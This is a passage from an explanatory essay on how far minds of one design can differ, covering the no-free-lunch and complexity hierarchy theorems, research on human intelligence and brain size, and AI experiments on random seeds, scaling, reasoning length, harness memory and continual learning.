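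The two sides also agreed more about the state of AI at the time than their December exchange suggested. LeCun had said language models would never reach human-level intelligence. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Hassabis had called current systems "nowhere near" that level.

### No free lunch

Both sides cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In a simple example, each of ten closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, which gives 1,024 possible arrangements, and someone wants to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. If all the arrangements are equally likely, the opened boxes give no information about the others, so opening them from left to right, at random or by an elaborate plan takes the same number of openings on average. A plan that does better than another on some arrangements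 does worse on others by the same total amount.

Averaged over all possible problems, all learning algorithms do equally well. For example, if every possible future were equally likely, someone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow would do no better than someone who expects it not to.

Real environments are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones, because they contain regularities such as seasons, grammar and objects that stay where people put them. Most possible sequences of 0s and 1s have no pattern to learn, and fewer than one in a thousand have a description at least eleven bits shorter than the sequence itself. If whoever hid the coins tended to use neighbouring boxes, a searcher who looks next to each coin she finds will beat one who avoids those boxes. One algorithm can therefore outperform another in every environment that anybody cares about without contradicting the theorem.

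Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a truly general system isn't feasible. They restate it as an extreme case of the trade-off between tasks, in which finite energy is spread over infinitely many of them. That is a different argument from the theorem, and it assumes that a mind must spend energy on every task in advance. Someone who could learn either Mandarin or plumbing needn't spend any effort on plumbing until they need it. The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, because if all problems count equally, their advantage on their own problems is cancelled by their losses on others.

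Their better argument is about planning. Even simplified planning problems, in which an agent has to find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, quickly become intractable in the worst case. An agent that deals only with certain kinds of environment can use their structure to avoid those cases. They add that planning is still possible in practice, but there is no reason to expect that handling arbitrary environments takes little computation.

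### A limit on learning programs

Hassabis claims that a general architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This is too strong if it means that one fixed program could do all the learning. A universal computer can predict any computable pattern if it is given the right program, but finding the pattern from examples is harder.

A program that predicts the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. No such program can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor, a second program can run it on the bits so far and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, because the second program computes it, but the predictor gets every bit wrong, and more time, memory or data won't help.

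Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used this construction in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) to show that powerful general predictors must be complex. Let K(p) be the length in bits of the shortest program for a predictor p. The program that defeats p consists of p and a short set of extra instructions, which takes some fixed number of bits, c. The complexity of the defeating sequence is therefore at most K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n. It follows that:

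K(p) > n − c

Legg showed that a predictor that can learn every pattern of up to a million bits of complexity must itself be roughly a million bits long. No short program can therefore learn everything, and a longer program can learn some patterns that a shorter one never will. Two learning programs can both be very general, have unlimited time and memory, and still differ in what they can learn. Legg also showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving how powerful such predictors are once they pass a moderate level of complexity.

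This result counts against the claim that all general learners have the same range, but its practical importance is unclear. The sequence that defeats a predictor is built to defeat that particular predictor. A mind would meet such a sequence mainly when facing an opponent who has a copy of its program, as in a game where one player wins by guessing which side of a coin the other will show. The bound also assumes that the predictor has no source of information except the sequence, but a person can read a book or ask a friend, and a developer can give a program new code. Brains and large AI models are also already very complex, so the result doesn't identify any useful skill that one of them could learn and the other couldn't.

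### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Differences between minds are much easier to prove once time is limited. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers given substantially more time can solve problems that no program could solve within the original limit. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps for an input of length n, but no program can solve them in about n². The proof resembles Legg's. It constructs a program that reads another program's code, runs that program on its own code for the permitted number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer, which takes a little more than the permitted time. No program that stays within the permitted time can match this one on every input, because the two give different answers when the input is the faster program's own code. The space hierarchy theorem proves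 the same for memory.

These theorems describe how the effort grows as problems get larger. They don't show that any particular problem of a particular size is beyond a slow mind, because a table of ready-made answers would handle any finite list of problems. But a table with a sensible reply for every possible five-minute conversation would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that philosophers are wrong to treat this growth in effort as a mere practical detail once they know a problem is computable.

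The rate of growth determines how much a faster mind gains. Suppose a machine can handle at most 40 items in the time it has, and an otherwise identical machine is 1,000 times faster.

| How effort grows with the number of items, n | Example | Slower machine | Faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | Checking each document for a name | 40 | 40,000 |
| With n² | Comparing every document with every other | 40 | About 1,260 |
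| Doubling with each extra item | Testing every combination of ingredients | 40 | About 50 |

In the first case, the faster machine handles problems 1,000 times larger. In the second, it handles problems about 32 times larger, because 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. In the last, it gains only about 10 items, because ten doublings multiply the effort by 1,024. Each further thousandfold speed-up would add about 10 more, so going from 40 ingredients to 140 would take a machine about 10³⁰ times faster, which is far beyond any plausible improvement in hardware.

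Some methods scale even worse. Suppose a machine finds the shortest route through a set of cities by measuring every possible route. If it can barely handle 20 cities, making it 1,000 times faster lets it handle only 22. Yet mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out nearly all the routes without measuring them. These methods are faster on some maps than on others, but where they work well, they help far more than a faster machine would. The problem is even easier if a route slightly longer than the shortest is acceptable.

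Deutsch made the related point to Pinker that the main thing a universal machine lacks is the knowledge that would go into a program for the task. A slower mind that knows a good method can beat a much faster one that doesn't. If both know the same methods, the faster mind's lead may be enormous on one kind of problem and hardly noticeable on another.

### When memory is the limit

Running a machine faster does not help if it has run out of memory. A machine with 10 bits of memory can be in only 1,024 different states. If it gets no new input and makes no random choices, then within 1,024 steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same steps forever. Running it 1,000 times faster makes it reach that point sooner but does not give it any more states.

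Suppose a machine hears a 1,000-bit message once, then hears another and has to say whether the two are the same. It needs a different state for every possible first message, which takes 1,000 bits of memory. With 999 bits, at least two different messages would leave it in the same state, and no amount of thinking would let it tell which one it had heard.

External notes solve this problem. If the machine writes the first message down, it can compare the two messages bit by bit, and needs only about ten bits of its own memory to keep its place. Deutsch says that pencil and paper extend the mind in this sense, and he quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

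But notes take time to use. A detective might have 100 clues on separate cards, four of which together identify the culprit, although no smaller group of them looks suspicious. If she can hold four clues in mind at once, she may have to try nearly four million combinations. At ten seconds each, that would take well over a year without sleep. A mind that could hold all 100 clues at once might see the connection much sooner, although it might also have to search.

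Notes are less reliable as a substitute for understanding. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book says that with unlimited paper and time he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, and still have no idea what to make of the result. Another says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the rules for combining "true" and "false", but he wouldn't have known why he was doing it or been able to work out a rule he had forgotten. He thinks Einstein's pencil helped because Einstein took the important results back into his head and could reason further with them there.

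Whether a person can hold an idea in mind all at once depends on the idea. A student may need ten pages to prove a theorem but afterwards remember in one sentence why it is true. The proof that four colours are enough for any map, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976, relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians can verify the program and be confident that the theorem is true, but nobody holds all the cases in mind. A mind with a much larger working memory might survey them as easily as a person surveys a short list, though there may be nothing to understand beyond the fact that every case checks out.

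Deutsch's full answer is to enlarge the memory itself. If a person could think with new hardware as she does with her neurons, its contents would be part of her memory rather than notes. Patel objected that people can't expand the speed and memory of their brains so easily, and at present he is right. The owner of an AI system can rent faster chips and more memory immediately, while a person who wants to keep up has to rely on notes and a computer.

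## How people and other animals differ

Human brains have much the same parts in the same places, and nearly everyone learns to talk, cook and find their way around a town. Yet some people become mathematics professors, while others struggle with fractions after years of lessons. Comparing people is therefore a natural way to test how far minds of one design can differ, though an imperfect one, because people also differ in schooling, health and effort.

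### The general factor

In 1904 Charles Spearman discovered that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, which is the pattern behind the general factor. John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies and found this pattern in every one, as Deary, Cox and Hill report in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021). The general factor accounted for about 40% of the differences in people's scores. The rest came from abilities in particular domains, such as memory, from skill at particular tests, and from chance. Two people with the same general score can therefore have quite different strengths and weaknesses.

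The factor doesn't depend much on the choice of tests, since two different sets of tests rank people in much the same order. It is also stable over time, since scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about age 80.

Nobody knows what causes the general factor. One property, such as speed, might help with every test, but Godfrey Thomson showed long ago that the same pattern of scores could arise without one. If each test draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them, scores on all the tests will be positively correlated. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman adds that harmful mutations might impair many mental mechanisms at once. He thinks it highly unlikely that a single process produces the general factor.

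### Working memory, speed and brain size

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that another accounts for. A correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, for example, means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ. The average IQ is 100, and about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of it. Someone whose brain is larger than 84% of other people's would be expected to score 3.6 points above average. But knowing everyone's brain volume would only reduce the typical error in guessing their IQ from 15 points to 14.6.

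*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) summarises the research on working memory and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. The largest review of intelligence and processing speed is *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008), and the largest on brain volume is *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022).

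| Measure | Evidence | Correlation with intelligence | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, average across samples | 86 samples | 0.48 | 23% |
| Working memory, estimated from several tests at once | 14 data sets | 0.72 | 52% |
| Time to react to a single signal | Review of 172 studies with 53,542 people | −0.22 | 5% |
| Time to choose among eight signals | The same review | −0.40 | 16% |
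| Brain volume | 194 samples with over 26,000 people | 0.24 | 6% |

The correlations for reaction time are negative because people with higher scores take less time.

Working memory has the strongest link. In 1990 Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal found that it correlated with reasoning at 0.80 to 0.90 in four samples, and concluded that reasoning ability was little more than working-memory capacity. But the working-memory tests and the reasoning tests both included arithmetic, so anyone good at arithmetic would do well on both. Later estimates also depend on method. One team reanalysed the data behind the table's average of 0.48, corrected what it saw as faults in the method, and got 0.85.

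If a larger working memory makes people better at reasoning, training it should raise their test scores. An early experiment found such a gain, but two later ones with better controls didn't. A meta-analysis of 87 studies found large improvements on the trained tasks, small ones on other tests of working memory, and almost none on abilities such as reading comprehension and arithmetic. But this is only weak evidence against a causal link, because the training hardly enlarged working memory in general.

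Hagemann and colleagues tried the reverse. They asked 60 people to solve visual pattern puzzles while doing a second task, which for some participants took up the part of working memory that directs attention. This interference lowered their puzzle scores and explained 15% of the variance in them. In a second experiment, the same interference explained 40% of the variance on tests of working memory itself. So working memory affects reasoning, but other things must matter too. The experiment also doesn't show how much extra working memory would help, because reducing a capacity can harm performance even if increasing it wouldn't improve performance.

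The first study to compare brain volume with intelligence using modern scans reported a correlation of 0.51. Larger studies have found much weaker correlations. Pietschnig and colleagues tried many reasonable ways of combining the data and mostly got correlations in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37. Deary and colleagues report 0.276 in a single British sample of 18,426 people. Better intelligence tests tend to give higher correlations, up to 0.39 according to *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, but even a correlation of 0.39 leaves about 85% of the variance in intelligence unexplained.

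The correlation between brain size and intelligence doesn't show that a bigger brain makes someone more intelligent. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) attributes the correlation to shared genetic factors. Some genes might raise intelligence by enlarging the brain, or they might affect the two separately. Comparing siblings removes many differences between families, and early sibling studies of fewer than 100 people found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher on intelligence tests. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) uses a larger sibling comparison and genetic data to argue that brain size does have some effect.

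### Whether thinking faster makes people cleverer

*Binet's Error* describes an old theory that people differ much like the two computers with different speeds. In this theory, everyone uses essentially the same mental program on easy tasks, but some people have faster processors, which gives them an advantage on everything. The correlation with reaction time fits this theory, but it would also appear if understanding a task well made people quicker at it, or if a third property, such as healthier nerve fibres or more motivation, improved both speed and reasoning.

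Time limits on the tests are another possible explanation, but they seem to account for only part of the link. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* found a correlation of −0.42 between reaction time and reasoning, which weakened to −0.32 after a statistical adjustment for time pressure.

The most direct evidence comes from a double-blind experiment in which Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018, *Faster, but not smarter*) gave participants nicotine through the skin. Nicotine shortened their reaction times on a memory task but had no significant effect on their intelligence scores. The team suggests that features of brain structure produce both speed and intelligence, so increasing speed alone wouldn't raise intelligence.

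But the experiment was small, probably with fewer than 50 people. Schubert and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.078 in a conference abstract, not far from the conventional threshold of 0.05, so they can't rule out a modest effect. *Smoking and Raven IQ* reports the opposite result, with participants scoring higher on pattern puzzles when they smoked than when they didn't. If they were regular smokers, withdrawal may have lowered their scores in the session without smoking.

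Kaufman and his colleagues found that general intelligence correlated with how accurately people solved a set of 70 reasoning problems, but not with how quickly they solved them. Being slightly faster probably wouldn't let a person solve many problems that she couldn't already solve with plenty of time, though she would finish more work before a deadline.

### How wide the human range is

Chess has an unusually good scale for comparing people, called Elo. A player rated 400 above an opponent should score about ten points in every eleven games. A beginner is rated about 800, while Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. If the formula held over such a large gap, the beginner would score about one point against Carlsen in 160,000 games.

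Other fields have rougher measures. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, cites one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The best programmers are supposedly ten times as productive as the worst, though researchers dispute this. A 1957 study by William Shockley found gaps at least that large between scientists in the same laboratory. But these figures reflect practice, effort and luck as well as ability, and mostly compare people who were already good enough to enter the field.

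The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. All human brains are nearly identical compared with other brains that could exist. If so, a developer who has built a machine as clever as the village idiot may need only a little more work to match Einstein.

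AI Impacts thinks the range of human performance is wide, and points to how long AI has taken to cross it. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level in 1957 to a rating above any human's in 2006, though the early ratings come from unreliable sources. Draughts took about 38 years, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). AI Impacts also found that Go took over 30 years, and that StarCraft, a strategy video game, took about 20 to reach a high professional level. Image recognition took only three years, but that was the time between matching an untrained person and matching a trained one. AI Impacts did not measure a crossing time for mathematics or programming.

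Scott Alexander, whose FAQ gave the earlier example of a moderate take-off, had found the narrow reading very convincing. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he says the chess and Go records persuaded him that there was a strong case for the opposite view.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, passed the best human players after hours of practice against itself, but the first chess and Go programs as good as a weak human player came decades earlier. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* therefore rejects AlphaZero's quick rise as evidence that the range of human ability is narrow. The paper accepts that the jump may still matter for forecasting how fast a future system could pass people. Whether the hours or the decades are relevant depends on whether someone wants to know how long one system takes to learn or how long a field takes to make progress.

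Even the crossing times don't directly refute Yudkowsky. Computers became enormously faster between 1957 and 2006, and slow hardware may have limited chess programmers for much of that time. Imitating two different players could take very different amounts of computation even if their brains differed only slightly.

People can also differ widely in ability even though their brains are similar. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but AI Impacts notes that the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. It also expects people to differ in intelligence whether or not intelligence is easy to improve, because harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this is little evidence of how hard it would be to build a better one. So neither the similarity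 of human brains nor the spread in human ability gives a good estimate of how much work it would take to go beyond the human range.

### Specialists

Practice can make a person extraordinary at one thing without changing much else. In a 1980 experiment, a student spent more than 230 hours practising the recall of spoken digits, and went from about 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many of the digits as race times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six, so the practice had not increased his working memory in general. Savants are a more extreme case. Some can name the weekday for almost any date but need help with everyday tasks.

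People also reason better about some subjects than others, whatever their general ability. In a well-known puzzle, people must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 10% to 20% choose correctly when the cards show letters and numbers, but over 75% solve a version set in a familiar situation. Some evolutionary psychologists think that people have built-in mechanisms for detecting cheats and avoiding danger. Kaufman's team found that people did much better on problems about cheating and danger than on arbitrary ones. People with higher general intelligence were more accurate on both kinds, so specialised and general mechanisms probably work together.

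A person's profile of abilities also changes with age. Deary and colleagues report that vocabulary and general knowledge hold up fairly well into old age, while speed, memory and abstract reasoning decline. An older lawyer may therefore know more than she did at 30 but take longer to follow an unfamiliar argument.

### Ability, personality and values

Personality is only weakly linked to ability. Openness, which includes curiosity and an interest in ideas, has the strongest link. Its correlations with ability are 0.25 to 0.33 in the meta-analyses that *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* cites, which means it explains 6% to 11% of the variance. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports a correlation of −0.07 between general ability and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset, in data on 403,087 people. Neuroticism therefore explains about 0.5% of the variance.

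These figures are only indirect evidence about values, since two equally calm people may want very different things, and an anxious person may share a calm one's wish to cure malaria. But there is plenty of everyday evidence that able people pursue opposing aims, such as the brilliant scientists who have worked on both sides of wars. Knowing someone's test score gives little idea of what she will do with her abilities.

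### What separates species

Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Yudkowsky points out that a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Chimpanzees can't do anything like this, although they are close relatives of humans and their brains are about a third the size of human brains. He argues that this gap may have a different cause from the differences in intelligence between people.

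A property explains differences within a group only if it varies within the group. Nearly everyone can learn a language, so that ability explains almost none of the variation in adult test scores, though it might still explain much of the gap between people and chimpanzees. Conversely, small differences in working memory may separate two students without being what separates either of them from a chimpanzee.

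Human brains also differ in volume far less from one another than from chimpanzee brains, so we can't use the 6% figure for people to estimate the effect of tripling a brain's size. Scientific American reports that primate species with larger brains do tend to be better at general learning.

Brain size alone can't explain the difference, since elephants and whales have much larger brains than people. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* describes one proposed explanation, that more of their brain tissue controls their larger bodies. Relative to body size, the human brain is about seven times as large as those of other mammals and three times as large as those of other primates. But this measure also fails, because it ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas differently from their cognitive abilities.

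Researchers use g for the general factor within a species and G for a similar factor across species. In 2017 Judith Burkart and her colleagues argued that other animals have general intelligence too, and favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis to explain how it evolved. On this view, an animal that can learn from others gains more from a brain that learns well, so evolution favours such brains. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell (2017) objected that they used "general intelligence" in several senses that aren't equivalent. Other critics doubted that positive correlations between an animal's test scores show general intelligence. Thomson had raised much the same problem about people.

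Culture also changes what a brain of a given size can do. A schoolchild can use algebra without having to invent it, which took centuries. Average intelligence scores rose between generations in the mid-twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic evolution to be the cause. Psychologists still don't know why, but the cause must be largely environmental. Yet the tests remained just as reliable at ranking people of the same age. So here too, the difference between two groups can have a different cause from the differences within each.

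### Why software may differ more

Human working memories and reaction times vary within a fairly small range, so studying people can't show what would happen if someone's working memory became a thousand times larger. The effect might level off after a small increase, or a much larger memory might make whole new kinds of problem manageable. A computer's owner can also make a program run many times faster, which is a much larger change than nicotine made to people's reaction times.

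People's traits also tend to be correlated. Someone with a good memory may also be healthier, more patient and better educated, so psychologists need elaborate studies to separate the effects. With software, a developer can give two copies of the same model different amounts of memory or time and change nothing else. This makes the effect of each much easier to measure in machines than in people.

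Human values probably vary less than the values of possible machines. Nearly all people feel hunger, fear pain and grow up depending on others, so the weak links found in people between personality and ability might not hold for a mind without that history. There are also no human data on what ten thousand copies of one experienced engineer could do together.

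## Experiments that change an AI model's time, memory or training

AI researchers can retrain a language model from a different random start, let it think for longer, or change what it carries over from one step to the next, and then give both versions the same test. If only one thing has changed, that change explains any difference in the scores that is too large to be chance.

### Same recipe, different random start

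A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and, usually, the order of its training texts. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds are like identical twins raised in the same home.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All fifty models learned from the same collection of English text. Models of the same size mostly got similar scores on multiple-choice tests, except for two of the ten largest, whose training became unstable and whose scores dropped.

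Models with similar scores still often chose different answers. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On a question with four equally popular options, two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, and a value of 0.5 means that they agree about 63% of the time. A different seed can therefore change which questions a model gets right with little effect on its total score. But these models are tiny by current standards and had to guess on many questions, which makes them disagree more, so stronger models may differ less.

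Chance also affects whether a small model acquires a particular skill at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same family of models on continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, depending on the random seed used in training. Models of the two largest sizes learned it with all ten seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

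The skill usually appeared suddenly, when certain attention heads changed. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on to predict the next one. The team took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version saved just after the skill appeared and imposed them on the version saved just before. This gave the earlier version most of the skill, which is strong evidence that it had lacked the skill because of its attention patterns.

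Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that such luck can mislead anyone who trains only one model of each size. For some skills, models of the same size split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. Suppose 30% of small models succeed and 90% of larger ones do. Someone who trains one of each has a 63% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, and might wrongly conclude that the skill requires a large model.

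### More computation and data

Making a model bigger has a much larger and more reliable effect than changing its seed. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that language models' prediction error fell smoothly as the number of weights, the amount of training text and the computation grew. With enough text, ten times as many weights reduced the error by about 16%. Two years later, DeepMind showed that the balance between size and text matters too. Its Chinchilla model had a quarter as many weights as an earlier model, Gopher, but trained on more than four times as much text. Both models used about the same computation in training, and Chinchilla did better on most tests.

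These early scaling laws describe average error, which can fall smoothly while individual skills appear abruptly. They also don't measure how useful a given reduction in error is. On the hardest tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, models of all five sizes did no better than guessing.

Scaling experiments are probably the most direct evidence that one learning algorithm can produce minds of very different capability. They are less useful for explaining why, because a larger model can store more facts and also does more arithmetic for every token, and its advantage could come from either. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on artificial puzzles, varying the number of attention heads separately from their size. Adding heads kept helping, but enlarging each head brought little benefit beyond a certain size.

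### More time to think

Changing how long a trained model thinks is a cleaner experiment, because the model's weights stay the same. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) controlled how many tokens of reasoning two models wrote before they answered 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. If a model began to end its reasoning early, the software added the word "Wait" to keep it going. When the model reached the token limit, the software made it answer.

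| Tokens of reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-32B, % correct | s1-32B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 6,000 | 50.2 | 44.5 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the first 1,500 extra tokens added almost 10 percentage points, while the 4,000 tokens after the first 8,000 added only 2. On another set of problems graded by difficulty, the best token limit was about 1,000 for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

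Zhou and colleagues also argue that too much thinking makes a model's answers worse. One model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. Given 8,000, it changed its answer to 198 after reasoning that it had counted some cases twice.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell by 0.9 points at the end, or about half a problem out of 60. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports 61 changes from right to wrong after 8,000 tokens and only 43 from wrong to right, yet accuracy was about a point higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. To check whether forcing the models to continue had caused the errors, the team looked at 312 answers where the model had reasoned at length without being forced to. Accuracy fell with length there too, but models tend to reason for longer about harder problems, so this doesn't show that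 the extra reasoning caused the mistakes.

Those two models are small and no longer recent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested stronger models with far longer limits. It covered up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and compared the limits that evaluators typically use with much larger ones.

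| Test | Typical limit, tokens | Larger limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
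| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Raising the time limit more than 600-fold clearly did little to improve results on HealthBench.

These curves can't fall, because each run gets credit for its best answer so far. They also reflect more than thinking time, since a model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs of the main experiment it got feedback on whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, trying again added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A person would also be more likely to open a combination lock with 999 attempts, without reasoning any better. When the team counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most of the tests.

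Newer models tended to make better use of the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving sooner than most of the later ones. Two models with similar scores under a low token limit may therefore score very differently under a high one, so it's better to compare them at several limits.

### The same model with different memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games. A language model can't see the screen or press a button by itself, so it needs a harness, the software that sends it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the organisation's September 2026 tests of OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses.

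With the standard harness, Astra relied on a set of visible notes as its memory and had to decide what to keep in them. The other harness used memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it used compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue from earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that influences how much the model thinks.

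| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, % | OpenAI's memory features, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra-high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two figures most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Both are very large differences for a model whose weights didn't change.

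The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The second harness both kept hidden reasoning and compacted the conversation, and ARC Prize didn't report the effect of each alone. With no reasoning effort, the score still rose by more than 60 points, even though there was presumably little hidden reasoning to keep, so keeping more of the conversation may have mattered most. But Astra may also have been trained with OpenAI's memory features, in which case the standard harness made it work in an unfamiliar way.

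The amount of computation also differed. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, runs with OpenAI's features used 49% fewer tokens in total and finished about 3.7 times faster. On the standard harness, Astra may have wasted much of its time rediscovering things it had failed to write down. To isolate the effect of memory, an experimenter would have to hold the effort and the form of the notes constant and change only how much the model could carry forward.

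On the standard harness, Astra did worse with its effort setting at low than at none. The run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, roughly half as much as the run with none, perhaps because better plans needed fewer moves. Setting a model to think more before each move can therefore reduce the total thinking a game requires.

Different harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had used the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

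### Models that keep learning

Notes and compaction help a model within one game. A worker who stays in a job for a year also uses what they learned on one assignment in the next. Most language models can do this only through stored notes.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests this kind of learning with 120 sequences of professional tasks. Each sequence has five levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. The weights never change, but the system can save and reuse lessons. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5 in its Claude Code software, cleared 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the sequences.

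These scores can't show how much the systems learned along the way. A system that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level would clear about 46% of the levels and complete about 24% of the sequences, which is very close to the actual result. The systems might still have learned something if the later levels were harder. Running the same model with its saved lessons switched off would test this.

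Another approach is to keep changing the weights while people use the model. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that stores an agent's past attempts and repeatedly trains the agent on them. An agent trained this way did better on later scenarios, and forgot less, than one given past experience in its context window. But they tested the system on only one task, in which the agent faced an adversary.

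The usual danger of changing the weights is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers noticed in neural networks as early as 1989. The same weights encode many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can damage old ones. People forget things too, but learning to bake doesn't normally make a lawyer forget contract law.

How much a model forgets seems to depend on how it learns. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce supplied example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for similar gains on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same in two families of models and attributed the difference to training on the model's own answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic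 forgetting* (2026) found that, in a model with 3 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning taught the new task faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted more of the model's existing circuits.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this explanation. They think supervised fine-tuning looks bad largely because researchers choose the settings that give the best score on the new task. They trained a model to use software tools, once with typical settings and once with smaller adjustments to the weights and fewer examples per adjustment. The second version scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, or about one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on a range of older skills. In one of Chen and colleagues' own experimental setups, supervised fine-tuning with better settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused almost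 no forgetting.

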